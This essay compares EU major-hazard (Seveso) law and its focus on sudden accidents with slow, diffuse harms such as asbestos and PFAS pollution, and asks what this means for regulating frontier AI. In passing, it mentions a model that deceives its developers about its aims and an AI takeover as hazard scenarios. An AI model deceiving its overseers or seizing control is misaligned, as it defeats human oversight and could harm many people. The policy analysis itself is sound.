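# Sudden Accidents and Cumulative Harms: Does AI Catastrophe Fit the Model of Major-Hazard Law?

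## Sudden accidents, slow harms and why the difference matters for AI

A major-hazard regime is a body of law that makes the operators of dangerous sites prevent sudden large accidents and prepare for any that still happen. The best-known example is the European Union's Seveso III Directive (*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012). In 2022 it covered 11,059 power plants, fuel stores, chemical works and other sites, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). In the past few years researchers, AI companies and a government institute have adopted methods from such regimes for the most capable AI models. These methods make good sense if a catastrophe caused by AI would resemble an explosion, but less sense if it would resemble the harm from asbestos, which killed people slowly and in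 many places, without any single accident that an inspector could have prevented.

### How a major-hazard regime works

The directive covers a site once it holds a set quantity of a dangerous substance. An annex lists the substances and gives most of them two thresholds. A site that holds 10 tonnes of chlorine enters the lower tier, and at 25 tonnes it enters the upper tier, where the duties are heavier. For petrol and other petroleum products, the thresholds are 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. Dioxins, a family of extremely toxic by-products, have a single threshold of one kilogram.

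A site can also qualify by addition. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and sums the fractions, taking health, physical and environmental hazards separately:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on site and Q is the threshold. Bromine's lower threshold is 20 tonnes, so six tonnes of chlorine and ten tonnes of bromine give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. This puts the site in the lower tier, although neither substance would have done so alone. The law therefore adds up small contributions, but only those that one site holds at one time. The formula does not count the combined holdings of a thousand sites, or one site's emissions over thirty years.

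Once a site exceeds the threshold, its operator must notify the authorities of the operator's name, the substances and their quantities, the activity and the surroundings. For a new site, the operator must do this before construction or operation starts. The operator must also write down a policy for preventing major accidents and carry it out. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report, identifying the possible accident scenarios and demonstrating that the plant's design, operation and maintenance are safe enough to deal with them. *The Seveso II Directive* (Wettig and Porter, 1999), which explains the previous version of the law, stresses that the burden of proof lies on the operator. The authority examines the report and must prohibit the use of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

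Next, the operator of an upper-tier site draws up an emergency plan for inside the fence, and public authorities draw up another for outside it. They must test both plans at least every three years, but the Commission found that in 2022 authorities had gone more than three years without testing 21% of the external plans. Governments mostly attributed this to the pandemic. People who live nearby receive instructions on what to do in an accident without having to ask, and planning authorities must keep suitable distances between such sites and housing. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has set a different timetable after a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

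The law is named after Seveso, an Italian town. On 10 July 1976 an uncontrolled reaction at the ICMESA chemical plant in neighbouring Meda, near Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin that spread over the town. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, recounts how the shock to European opinion led to the first Seveso Directive in 1982. The directive was also a response to other accidents, including an explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards* (1979) cites Seveso and Flixborough, along with accidents at Beek in the Netherlands and Manfredonia in Italy.

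That proposal also contains the distinction that the rest of this discussion depends on. The Commission divided industrial risk into "routine risks in normal operating conditions", such as a steady concentration of a toxic substance in workshop air, and "exceptional risks in abnormal operating conditions", such as explosions, fires and massive releases. The new law was to cover only the exceptional risks. *Major accident hazards* (2022), by the environmental policy institute IEEP, describes the directive's scope in the same terms.

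The Seveso Directive was restricted to accidents because other rules already covered slow exposure, however good or bad those rules were. When the Commission surveyed the nine member states of the time, it found plenty of law on pollution and on workers' health in normal operation, but patchy law on accidents. The rules on slow exposure have continued to develop separately. In June 2026 negotiators agreed on further standards for workers' exposure, according to the European Parliament's *Deal to improve worker protection against exposure to dangerous chemicals* (2026). Anyone who uses the Seveso Directive as a model for AI therefore also has to ask what would address slow harms.

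### Five features that separate an explosion from asbestos

"Sudden" and "slow" are imprecise, because a harm can be sudden in one respect and slow in another. Five features describe harms more exactly. The table applies them to two clear cases: a storage tank that explodes, and the decades in which workers breathed in asbestos, a mineral used in insulation whose fibres cause cancer of the lung and its lining.

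| Feature | What it measures | Tank explosion | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | How quickly the harmful process runs its course | Seconds or minutes | Years of breathing in fibres, with no day on which the harm began |
| Number of sources | How many sites or actors contribute | One tank, one operator | Mines, factories, shipyards and building sites, often several in one working life |
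| Spread of victims | How widely the harm falls | People on the site and close to it | Workers in many trades and countries, and some of their families |
| Traceability | How surely one can link an injury to its cause | High: investigators can look for the part that failed, and nothing else explains the burns | Good for the substance, poor for the source: which of four employers supplied the fibre that mattered? |
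| Delay | Time between exposure and visible harm | None for most injuries | Usually decades |

Each feature matters because some duty in a major-hazard regime depends on it. An emergency plan is useful only if there is an identifiable moment when someone can raise the alarm. Notification works only if there are few enough operators for an authority to list and visit. Safety distances and leaflets for neighbours work when the potential victims live near a known site. After an accident, the operator and the authority have to establish what happened and recommend how to prevent a repeat, which they can do only if the cause is traceable. Long delays make it harder to learn from harm in time to prevent more of it. After a plant fire, other plants can change their procedures within a month, whereas a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure is evidence about practices that the firm may have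 abandoned long ago, and the firm itself may no longer exist.

Asbestos exposure scores badly on nearly all of these. Every asbestos factory in Europe could have passed an inspection for explosion risk, and almost as many people would still have developed asbestos-related disease.

These features help define four terms. A *sudden event* is brief and has a clear start and an identifiable source, whether people feel the harm at once or later. *Cumulative harm* builds up over time from many small contributions, none of them serious alone. *Diffuse harm* affects many people slightly, so no single case looks like a disaster. *Systemic harm* is damage to a shared system, such as a market, a labour market or public debate, that arises from how its parts interact.

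Cumulative, diffuse and systemic harms are different, though writers often group them together as, roughly, "not an explosion". The differences will matter when the harm comes from software. A painter who inhales solvent in the same closed workshop for twenty years suffers harm that is cumulative but not diffuse. A single release of a pollutant that slightly raises the cancer risk of a million people does harm that is diffuse but not cumulative. A bank run is systemic because each depositor acts sensibly and the damage comes from their combined withdrawals, but it can be over in two days.

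Diffuse harm is the easiest of the three to underrate. The European Commission proposed new exposure limits for cobalt, 1,4-dioxane and a group of compounds found in soot and tar, and expected them to prevent about 1,700 lung cancers and 19,000 other illnesses over 40 years, according to EU Reporter's *Commission improves protection of workers with new chemical exposure limits*. That is about 43 lung cancers a year across the EU. A factory fire that killed 43 people would be major news across the EU, but these cancers appear one at a time, in different hospitals, among people who may also have smoked.

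### When the features come apart

The five features do not always occur together, so harms cannot be sorted neatly into two groups. The release at Seveso combined a sudden onset with a long delay. Wettig and Porter record no immediate deaths from it, but researchers who followed the residents for decades later reported raised rates of some cancers. The law can cover such a case because its definition of a major accident includes danger that is "immediate or delayed". An accident regime can therefore deal with slow illness, as long as the illness begins with an event at a site.

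A slow build-up can also end in sudden harm. A mining company may pump waste slurry behind a dam for years, with no single load being dangerous, until the dam gives way and the slurry reaches the valley within minutes. Seveso III covers working dams of this kind if they contain dangerous substances, so major-hazard law does apply to a slow build-up here, because it can end in a sudden collapse. Management failings can accumulate in much the same way. Wettig and Porter put them among the significant causes of over 90% of the accidents in the EU since 1982, and shortcuts and poor supervision tend to build up long before an accident. In 1996 legislators responded by requiring safety management systems, which try to catch this build-up before it causes an accident.

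The dam example complicates both sides of the argument about AI. Someone who expects a gradual catastrophe may have to grant that its last stage could be abrupt, and that an inspector at the right site could have seen it coming. Someone who expects a sudden one may have to grant that most of the damage to society's defences was done before the event. Whether a major-hazard regime could help depends less on the speed of the final stage than on whether the build-up happens at a particular site, under an operator whom the law can oblige to act. A dam has an owner, but it is much less obvious who would be responsible for a decline in the quality of public debate.

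### Why people compare frontier models with hazardous plants

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Several laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, much as Seveso III sets its thresholds in tonnes of dangerous substances. The case for treating the developers of these models like plant operators is that there are only a handful of them, each makes large, identifiable decisions such as whether to train or release a model, and a failure could hurt a great many people who had no part in those decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that frontier AI, in some uses, meets engineers' definition of a safety-critical system, which is one whose failure could kill people or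 seriously damage property or the environment.

The proposals follow the plant model quite closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government before large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case for the run, as the builders of nuclear power stations do, and eventually wait for approval. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the evidence shows that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use, much as a plant operator does in a Seveso safety report. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their own safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025),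 a review of this literature, finds the writers on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

Safety engineers are less sure that the AI field has understood the method it is borrowing. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly argue for a model's safety at the point of release, based on tests that found nothing dangerous. In aviation, they point out, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and an absence of crashes in testing would not be enough to show that it is safe. This is a serious criticism of how people have copied the method, but it leaves open whether the method suits the type of harm. Their worked example concerns two "hazardous events": a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that deceives its developers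 about its aims.

Much of this work treats catastrophes as single events. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk broadly enough to include severe disruption of the social and political order, which could happen gradually. Yet their illustrative safety case deems a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose that a model with a billion users raised each user's yearly risk of death by one in a million. It would kill about a thousand people a year, but the developer could still show that it had never caused such an event.

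The importance of that example depends on whether an AI catastrophe would come as a sudden event of the sort that a major-hazard regime can catch, or through cumulative, diffuse or systemic harm that such a regime would miss.

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the evidence is indirect, and some kinds of it inherently favour one answer. Legal texts, old and new, establish which harms a given rule covers, but they do not predict which harms will occur. The industrial record includes real deaths and long follow-up, but applying it to AI relies on an analogy between chemicals and software. For catastrophes without precedent there is only theoretical argument. Incident reports almost automatically favour the view that a catastrophe would be sudden, because a harm needs a date and a place before anyone can report it. Tests of reporting schemes can show how large that bias is. Data on whole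 populations of users can reveal small, widespread effects but seldom prove what caused them. Controlled experiments can prove a cause, but usually over weeks and in a few hundred or a few thousand people. Laws that governments have made for slow harms, such as workplace exposure, help show whether legislators know how to write the missing equivalent for AI.

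## How major-hazard statutes define their subject

Of five major-hazard definitions from the EU, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United States and Britain, only one contains the word "sudden". It is in the ILO's *Convention concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993), usually called Convention 174. The EU's Seveso III uses "uncontrolled developments" instead. In the United States, Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, covers accidental releases into the air, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) workplace rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* covers "catastrophic" releases. In Britain, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* cover oil and gas platforms.

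| Law | The event | The harm or danger | Delayed harm | Must it reach beyond the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III | A major emission, fire, explosion or similar occurrence resulting from "uncontrolled developments" | Serious danger to health or the environment | Covered expressly | No |
| Convention 174 | A "sudden occurrence", such as a major emission, fire or explosion | Serious danger to workers, the public or the environment | Covered expressly | No |
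| Clean Air Act, section 112(r) | An "unanticipated emission" into the ambient air | None in the definition, but the substance must be a dangerous one | Not mentioned | No, at least for accident reports |
| OSHA rule | A "major uncontrolled emission, fire, or explosion" | Serious danger to employees in the workplace | Not mentioned | No, and danger to neighbours alone is not enough |
| UK offshore rule | A fire, explosion, release, loss of well control, structural failure, diving emergency or other serious event | Usually death or serious injury, or a significant potential for it | Not mentioned | No |

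### Control, speed and surprise

The EU's Seveso III directive applies when something has gone out of control, the ILO's Convention 174 when something has happened suddenly, and the US Clean Air Act when an emission was unanticipated. A tank that explodes meets all three tests. Suppose instead that acid eats through the base of a tank and a toxic liquid seeps into the ground for eight months before anyone notices. The operator had no control over the leak and did not expect it, yet few people would call it sudden. Seveso III sets no limit on how long the "uncontrolled developments" may take, so a large enough leak could arguably qualify. The operator would have a good argument that Convention 174 does not cover the leak. Farmer (2012), in *Manual of European Environmental Policy*, calls the very similar definition in the previous Seveso directive "not precise", and this imprecision matters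 for slow leaks.

None of the three tests concerns how quickly people get hurt. Convention 174, like Seveso III, covers both immediate and delayed danger. A worker who develops cancer 25 years after breathing in a carcinogen during a ten-minute release is therefore the victim of a major accident, while a colleague who develops the same cancer after breathing in the same dose over ten years of normal shifts is not. EU legislators took delayed harm seriously enough to add more carcinogens to the directive's list in 2003, partly in response to new studies of them, as Farmer records. Of the five features, then, delay matters least to these definitions.

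An AI disaster could fit the major-accident model even if its victims were harmed years after the accident. If thieves stole an AI model from its developer and used it much later to make a weapon, the harm would still trace back to an identifiable loss of control. By contrast, a chatbot that worked as its developer intended would not fit the major-accident model, however much diffuse harm it did.

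A company that handed a few more decisions to AI systems every month would be harder to classify. It might eventually lose control without losing it on any particular day. That could fit "uncontrolled developments" quite well, but not "sudden occurrence".

### Who must be in danger, and how many

None of the five definitions requires a major accident to reach the public. Seveso III covers danger "inside or outside the establishment", and Convention 174 lists workers first. The OSHA rule covers only employees. The only people the offshore rule covers are those on the platform or working in connection with it, and *Safety cases*, a page by Britain's health and safety regulator, HSE, describes the aim as reducing risks to that workforce. The offshore rule also covers a major environmental incident if it results from one of the other listed events, such as a blowout.

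For the purpose of reporting accidents to the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates them, a release that never leaves the plant can count as an emission "into the ambient air", the phrase used in the Clean Air Act. The phrase makes the Act look like an exception because it suggests that the gas must leave the site, but the federal reporting rule defines ambient air as any part of the atmosphere "inside or outside a stationary source" (wording reproduced by FindLaw).

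Most of these definitions turn on danger, so an event can qualify before anyone dies. Numbers of casualties come in mainly when a legislator has to decide which accidents are serious enough to report. In Annex VI of Seveso III, the European Parliament and Council listed the major accidents that a government must notify to the European Commission. Any one of these consequences is enough:

- one death;
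- six people injured on the site, or one person outside it, who spend at least 24 hours in hospital;
- damage of €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it;
- lasting damage to half a hectare of protected habitat, or significant or lasting damage to 10 kilometres of river;
- effects in another country.

Evacuations count if they last more than two hours and the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500. Evacuating 200 people for two and a half hours would just qualify. Governments must also report any fire, explosion or accidental discharge involving at least 5% of the quantity that puts a site in the upper tier, even if nobody is hurt. For chlorine this is 1.25 tonnes, and for dioxins it is 50 grams.

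The thresholds in Annex VI are low, but they are single-incident thresholds, legal tests that count deaths or losses only when they arise from one incident. If a hundred separate accidents each put five workers in hospital, 500 people would be hospitalised, but none of the accidents would meet the test for on-site injuries.

Annex VI is also more likely to capture harm that appears early. Its environmental criteria come under the heading "Immediate damage to the environment", and governments must notify the Commission as soon as possible. The annex counts a death whenever it happens, but the notification is unlikely to include a cancer that appears 25 years later. Convention 174 has the same gap. Its definition includes delayed danger, but the report that an employer must write after an accident only has to describe the "immediate on-site consequences".

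The British offshore rule has the best-known casualty count of the group, death or serious injury to five or more people, but that count applies only to "any other event arising from a work activity". For a fire, an explosion, a loss of well control or a release of a dangerous substance, one death or a significant potential for one is enough. The regulations treat a platform that normally has nobody on board as if people were there. The detachment of a diving bell is also a major accident, whether or not the divers survive.

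The drafters named the dangerous events they could foresee and used a casualty count only for the rest. This approach seems sensible, and it is relevant to AI laws that rely on casualty counts for their central definition. A casualty count is most useful when nobody can list the dangerous events in advance, but unless the law also covers potential harm, it hardly applies until many people are already hurt.

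### Where slow exposure goes instead

Each of these systems covers slow exposure in other provisions. In the EU, Directive 2004/37/EC limits workers' exposure to carcinogens and similar substances. The ILO has the Chemicals Convention of 1990, which the preamble to Convention 174 mentions. In the United States, OSHA sets permissible exposure limits for workers, and the rest of section 112 of the Clean Air Act deals with routine emissions that reach the public. In Britain, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 require employers to control exposure.

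The Clean Air Act shows the contrast most clearly, because Congress put both regimes in one section. For routine emissions, a plant is a "major source" if it emits, or could emit, 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons a year of several combined. Congress also required regulators to consider smaller sources "individually or in the aggregate". Regulators had to list enough types of small source to cover 90% of small-source emissions of the 30 pollutants that most threaten health in cities. Unlike the Seveso formula, the routine rules therefore add up emissions over a year and across thousands of sites.

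Regulators may add a pollutant to the routine list because it causes cancer, is toxic over long periods or builds up in living things, but not because of the accidental releases that section 112(r) covers. For the accident list, they must consider how severe the *acute* health effects of a release would be, how likely a release is and how many people it might expose.

Some chemicals are on both lists, including ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment and can cause cancer. The accident rules apply if a tank of it ruptures, while the rules for routine emissions apply if a plant vents a little of it every day for decades, even though the venting might well harm the neighbours more than a small rupture would.

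The third edition of the OECD's *Guiding Principles for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response*, international guidance published in 2023, defines a chemical accident as an unintentional event at a hazardous installation that has the potential to cause harm. It excludes "long-term events, such as chronic pollution", and the long clean-up after an accident.

All this is good evidence of what legislators and officials chose to cover, but poor evidence of which type of harm is larger, because they had other reasons for their choices. According to Farmer, negotiators spent a further 18 months on the first Seveso Directive because France would not accept duties towards neighbouring countries. The French government feared that similar duties for its nuclear power stations would follow. Britain wanted to restrict the directive to substances that directly affect people.

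The EU later amended the directive in response to particular disasters: in 1987 after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, in 1988 after a chemical spill into the Rhine, and in 2003 after a cyanide spill in Romania and explosions in the Netherlands and France. A law amended this way will tend to follow the harms that make headlines, so the length of its list of explosives is no reason to think that explosions kill more people than dust does.

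### What American courts made of "sudden"

American insurers tried to limit pollution coverage to sudden events by writing "sudden" into their policies, and courts have argued for decades about what the word means. A legislature that used the same word to limit an AI law might lead to the same dispute.

The Supreme Court of Florida's opinion in *Dimmitt Chevrolet, Inc. v. Southeastern Fidelity Insurance Corp* (1993) describes how the standard liability policy for American businesses changed. Until 1966, it covered damage caused by "accident". Insurers then extended it to any unintended "occurrence", including continuous or repeated exposure. From 1970 they excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". An insurer might therefore have to pay for twenty years of seepage if "sudden" meant unexpected, but not if it meant abrupt.

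The Florida case concerned two car dealerships that had sold their used engine oil to a recycling company. The recycler kept oily sludge in unlined ponds, from which chemicals leached into the soil and groundwater over many years. The US Environmental Protection Agency held the dealerships partly responsible for the clean-up, and they sought coverage from their insurer. In 1992 the court ruled for the dealerships. Less than a year later it withdrew that opinion and decided, by four votes to three, that "sudden" includes abruptness. Justice Grimes, who had changed sides, wrote that he could not "wrench the words 'sudden and accidental' to mean 'gradual and accidental'". The court's main argument was that "accidental" already means unexpected, so "sudden" would add nothing unless it referred to time.

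The Supreme Court of New Mexico came to the opposite conclusion about a uranium company. In 1979 a dam at one of its mines gave way and released about 94 million gallons of radioactive liquid, but neither side mentioned this in its arguments. The insurer argued that the contamination at the mines came from discharges over a period of years. Serna (2012), in *United Nuclear Corporation v. Allstate Insurance Company*, wrote for a unanimous court that "sudden" in the policies meant "unexpected". Dictionaries give both meanings. This reading does not necessarily make "sudden" redundant, because "accidental" can mean unintended, which is not quite the same as unexpected, and insurance policies use many near-synonyms anyway.

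In older boiler and machinery insurance, too, courts had long treated a breakdown as "sudden" if nobody foresaw it, even when it began with a crack that grew slowly. There was also evidence that insurers had assured state regulators in about 1970 that the new clause merely clarified existing cover and was aimed at deliberate polluters. The Florida majority had refused to consider this history because it found the wording clear.

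Serna listed seven other state supreme courts that had found the word "sudden" ambiguous and seven that had found it clear, and described courts as almost evenly divided. IRMI's *sudden and accidental*, an entry in an insurance reference work, reports that a majority of courts eventually required a brief period. A New York appeal court took that view in 2024 in a dispute over a petrol additive that had polluted groundwater, and ruled for the insurers although the government had required the additive (New York Appellate Digest, *In This Groundwater Pollution Case, the Pollution Exclusion in the Insurers' Policies*, 2024). *Pollution Exclusion Coverage Update*, a law firm's summary, says that a discharge had to happen "abruptly or within a short timespan" to be sudden.

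The split partly reflects a special rule of insurance law, under which courts generally read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour because the insurer wrote it. A court interpreting a safety statute would not have that reason to read "sudden" as "unexpected", so we cannot predict from these cases how judges would read Convention 174 or an AI law. But the cases show that experienced judges can disagree about whether "sudden" refers to time at all, even when it appears in almost the same sentence.

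The Florida decision raises a further problem that even a precise definition of "sudden" would not solve. Some of the pollution came from separate spills and leaks, and a dike collapsed in 1978. Several of these events were presumably quick, but the court held that they were not "sudden and accidental", because spills happened repeatedly in the ordinary business of recycling oil. An AI developer with a minor security failure every few weeks would raise the same question of whether each failure is an accident or whether together they are a normal result of how the company works.

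In the mid-1980s insurers abandoned the distinction by introducing an "absolute" exclusion, which removed cover for government-ordered pollution clean-ups, whether the discharge was abrupt or slow. Companies and insurers still dispute the older policies. Residents of Willowbrook, Illinois, alleged that a sterilisation plant's ethylene oxide emissions over more than 35 years had given them cancer and other diseases. The companies they sued wanted an insurer to pay about $124 million in legal costs under policies from the 1980s, according to Bloomberg Government's *AIG Set for Illinois Fight Over Authorized Emissions Coverage* (2025). The companies argued that the state had permitted the emissions. In January 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a permit does not affect whether a pollution exclusion applies, as Honigman's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Pollution Exclusion Applies Regardless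 of Government Permit* explains.

Drafters of an AI law could avoid some of these disputes by defining the event as a loss of control, as the EU does. They would then have to decide what it means for a company to be in control of an AI system, which is much harder to specify than what a tank contains.

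## What the industrial record shows about each kind of harm

Accidents at Seveso sites killed about ten people a year across the EU between 2019 and 2022. In Great Britain alone, lung diseases from past exposure at work kill about 11,000 people a year. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects how well two different bodies of law have worked, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears of how dangerous each kind of harm is.

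### Ten deaths a year and eleven thousand

Governments enter serious chemical accidents in a shared EU database called eMARS. According to the European Commission's 2025 report on Seveso III, the database held 87 published events for 2019–2022 among about 11,000 sites: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one "other" event. That is 15.5 major accidents a year, or about one a year for every 700 sites. The report's conclusions give a figure of 22 major accidents a year, but that counts all 87 events, including near misses.

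The casualty figures do not agree either. The Commission's text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries, while the yearly numbers in its chart add up to 24 deaths and 96 injuries. The chart shows no deaths for 2021, although an explosion at a waste plant in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people that July. One possible reason is that the published data leave out accidents still under investigation. The Commission also warns that reports can arrive between six months and two years after the event, which may be why the database has only six major accidents for 2022, against 24 for 2021. The true toll is probably higher, but no plausible correction would raise it from ten deaths a year to a thousand.

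| Cause of death | Place and period | Deaths | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Seveso sites | EU, 2019–2022 | 40 in four years (24 in the chart) | Governments' reports on single events |
| Work accidents of every kind | Great Britain, 2025/26 | 126 | Reports of individual deaths |
| Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes | Great Britain, 2024 | 2,146 | Death certificates |
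| All asbestos-related disease | Great Britain, each year | About 5,000 | Partly an estimate |
| All lung disease from past exposure at work | Great Britain, each year | About 11,000 | Mostly an estimate |

The British figures come from HSE, including its *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Some of the deaths can be counted more directly than others. Hardly anything except asbestos causes mesothelioma, so a death certified as mesothelioma can almost always be attributed to asbestos. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, makes up 35% of HSE's 11,000 deaths, but smoking also causes it. Doctors cannot tell whether dust or smoking caused the disease in an individual patient, so the share caused by work has to be estimated statistically.

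Outside the workplace, the death tolls are higher still and the causes even harder to separate. The European Environment Agency attributed about 239,000 deaths in the EU in 2022 to fine-particle pollution above the level the World Health Organization recommends. Traffic, home heating and farming produce much of that pollution, so chemical plants cannot be responsible for all of these deaths.

One good objection to this comparison is that the accident figures describe today's factories, whereas the disease figures largely describe factories of fifty years ago. HSE points out that many current mesothelioma deaths reflect exposure before the 1980s, and the yearly number has fallen from an average of 2,508 in 2011–2020. Work accidents also killed many more people then. In 1974, the year of the Flixborough explosion, they killed 651 employees in Britain. That narrows the gap a good deal, but mesothelioma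 alone now kills more than three times that many people a year.

The other objection is that four years is too short a period to capture rare disasters. The gas leak at Bhopal killed several thousand people, far more than decades of European accident data would show. But if Europe had a release every ten years that killed 5,000 people, it would add 500 deaths a year, a tenth of Britain's annual toll from asbestos. For chemicals, then, slow harm probably remains larger even after a generous allowance for disasters. The amount in the tanks and the number of people living nearby limit how bad a chemical accident can be. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI, and people who fear a sudden AI catastrophe mostly have in mind something much larger than Bhopal. They would have good reason to stay worried after a few decades of low average tolls.

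### A Seveso site that polluted for decades

The chemical company Miteni made PFAS at Trissino, in the Veneto region of Italy. PFAS are a family of about 4,700 synthetic compounds that repel water and grease and hardly break down in nature. People excrete them very slowly. The body takes almost four years to clear half of its PFOA, one of the best-known PFAS.

Miteni's plant was covered by the Seveso directive, from 1994 according to the magazine Doppiozero. Italy's register of major-hazard sites, the *Inventario nazionale degli stabilimenti suscettibili di causare incidenti rilevanti* (Ministero dell'Ambiente, 2015), lists it in the upper tier. Throughout those years the plant was contaminating one of Europe's largest bodies of groundwater. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Relazione sulla diffusione delle sostanze perfluoroalchiliche* (Vignaroli, Braga and Zolezzi, 2022), traces the start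 of the pollution to 1966 or 1967, under an earlier owner. Researchers from Italy's national research council identified the plant as the source in March 2013, about 46 years later. By then the pollution affected an area with about 250,000 inhabitants.

The company had known much earlier from its consultants that its site was contaminated, according to the 2018 report by the same inquiry, the Commissione parlamentare di inchiesta sul ciclo dei rifiuti. In 1990 one firm found benzotrifluorides, another product of the plant, in soil across the area it examined. In 2004 a second firm advised Miteni to prepare a hydraulic barrier, a line of wells that pump out polluted groundwater before it leaves the site. Miteni built one in 2005, but told the authority in charge of wells only that it was making a minor change to its industrial water supply. The barrier did not contain the pollution. In 2009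 the consultants measured up to 6,430 micrograms of PFOA per litre under the plant, almost 13,000 times the level Italy's health institute later indicated for groundwater.

Public inspectors came close to finding out in 2005, when technicians from the regional environment agency, ARPAV, visited the plant to seal the meters on its wells. They saw no barrier, and an agency official later explained that the wells looked like any others that supply industrial water. But a photograph from July 2005 shows a metal sign labelled "hydraulic barrier". Prosecutors investigated agency staff and found some of their conduct negligent or superficial, but found no evidence of intent, and a judge closed the case in 2020. Greenpeace (2019) quotes a finding that ARPAV "inexplicably" failed to start a targeted check of Miteni immediately, although it knew the results of an earlier local study.

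It is less clear what Seveso inspectors checked at Trissino. The Ministero dell'Interno's *Piano nazionale delle ispezioni* (2019), the national plan for inspecting upper-tier sites, bases inspections on a systematic assessment of major-accident hazards. The plan dates from just after Miteni closed, but it implements a 2015 decree that was in force during the plant's last years. An inspector who followed that approach would look for what could burst, burn or escape, and would leave the groundwater, which had been absorbing the plant's waste since the 1960s, to someone else.

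When Miteni finally notified the authorities of the contamination in July 2013, it denied responsibility and blamed a serious accident in 1976, under the previous owner, which it said had spilled the chemicals into the ground. The company was attributing a slow harm to a sudden event in the past, for which someone else would have been at fault. The inquiry did not accept this explanation, noting that the source had never been removed and was still contaminating the water.

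Italian criminal law proved more flexible than the Seveso definition of a major accident. Prosecutors accused managers of causing an environmental disaster through conduct that took place at different times and was sometimes independent of what the others did, according to the charges published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament. In June 2025 a court in Vicenza convicted eleven people and acquitted four (Italy News Online, *Court jails chemical plant execs over PFAS water pollution*). The longest sentences were 17 years. The court also awarded €58 million to the environment ministry and between €15,000 and €20,000 each to individual residents and associations (L'Indipendente, *PFAS in Veneto, sentenza storica*, 2025). Miteni had gone bankrupt in 2018 because it could not afford the clean-up.

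Miteni is an awkward case for both sides when judged by the five features. The onset was very slow, the victims were spread over three provinces, and the delay was long. But the pollution had a single source at a known address, and researchers traced it there once they looked.

### What a known date does for the evidence

Unlike the pollution from Miteni, the release at Seveso happened on one afternoon, but the response was also delayed. The authorities began evacuating the worst-hit area just over two weeks after the release. Nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed chloracne, a severe skin disease that dioxin causes.

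Because the release happened at a known time and place, researchers could divide the area into zones by contamination and compare each with towns that the cloud had missed. The epidemiologist Angela Pesatori and colleagues traced cancers among residents up to 1996 and found about the expected number overall. In the two most contaminated zones, where fewer than 7,000 people lived, cancers of the blood and lymphatic system were more common than expected. In the worst zone, breast cancer was also more common from 15 years after the accident, though this finding is based on five cases. The Seveso Women's Health Study measured exposure more directly, using frozen blood that hospitals had kept from soon after the release. Among its 981 women, a tenfold higher level of dioxin was associated with a cancer rate about 80% higher over three decades.

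These results are suggestive but rest on small numbers. Dioxin from Seveso may have killed several dozen people, or very few. If that much doubt remains about one of the most closely studied industrial accidents in history, researchers are unlikely to be more certain about harms where nobody knows when the exposure began.

The PFAS pollution around Parkersburg, West Virginia, illustrates the effort this takes. DuPont began using PFOA, a type of PFAS, at a nearby plant in 1951, and in 1984 its own tests found the substance in local tap water. Residents sued in 2001, and the settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 people and a panel of three epidemiologists whom both sides accepted. By 2012 the panel had found a "probable link", meaning more likely than not, between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. This was 61 years after the exposure began, and it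 happened mainly because the lawsuit funded the research.

The corresponding evidence in Veneto is still thin. Nobody knows how many of the 250,000 residents the water has harmed, or how badly. A court first attributed a death to PFAS in May 2025, according to Certifico's *Veneto* (2026). The man had worked at Miteni from 1979 to 1992 and died in 2014.

Official death tolls for slow harms are biased toward harms that are easy to trace to a cause. Asbestos appears in the statistics because it causes a cancer that almost nothing else does. A substance that slightly raised the rate of a common disease could kill as many people without ever appearing in them.

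### Whether few accidents mean that accidents matter less

Low accident numbers alone don't show whether a hazard is well controlled or was small to begin with. The European Commission takes its low numbers as evidence that the Seveso Directive works, but someone comparing them with the asbestos figures might conclude that Europe worries too much about explosions.

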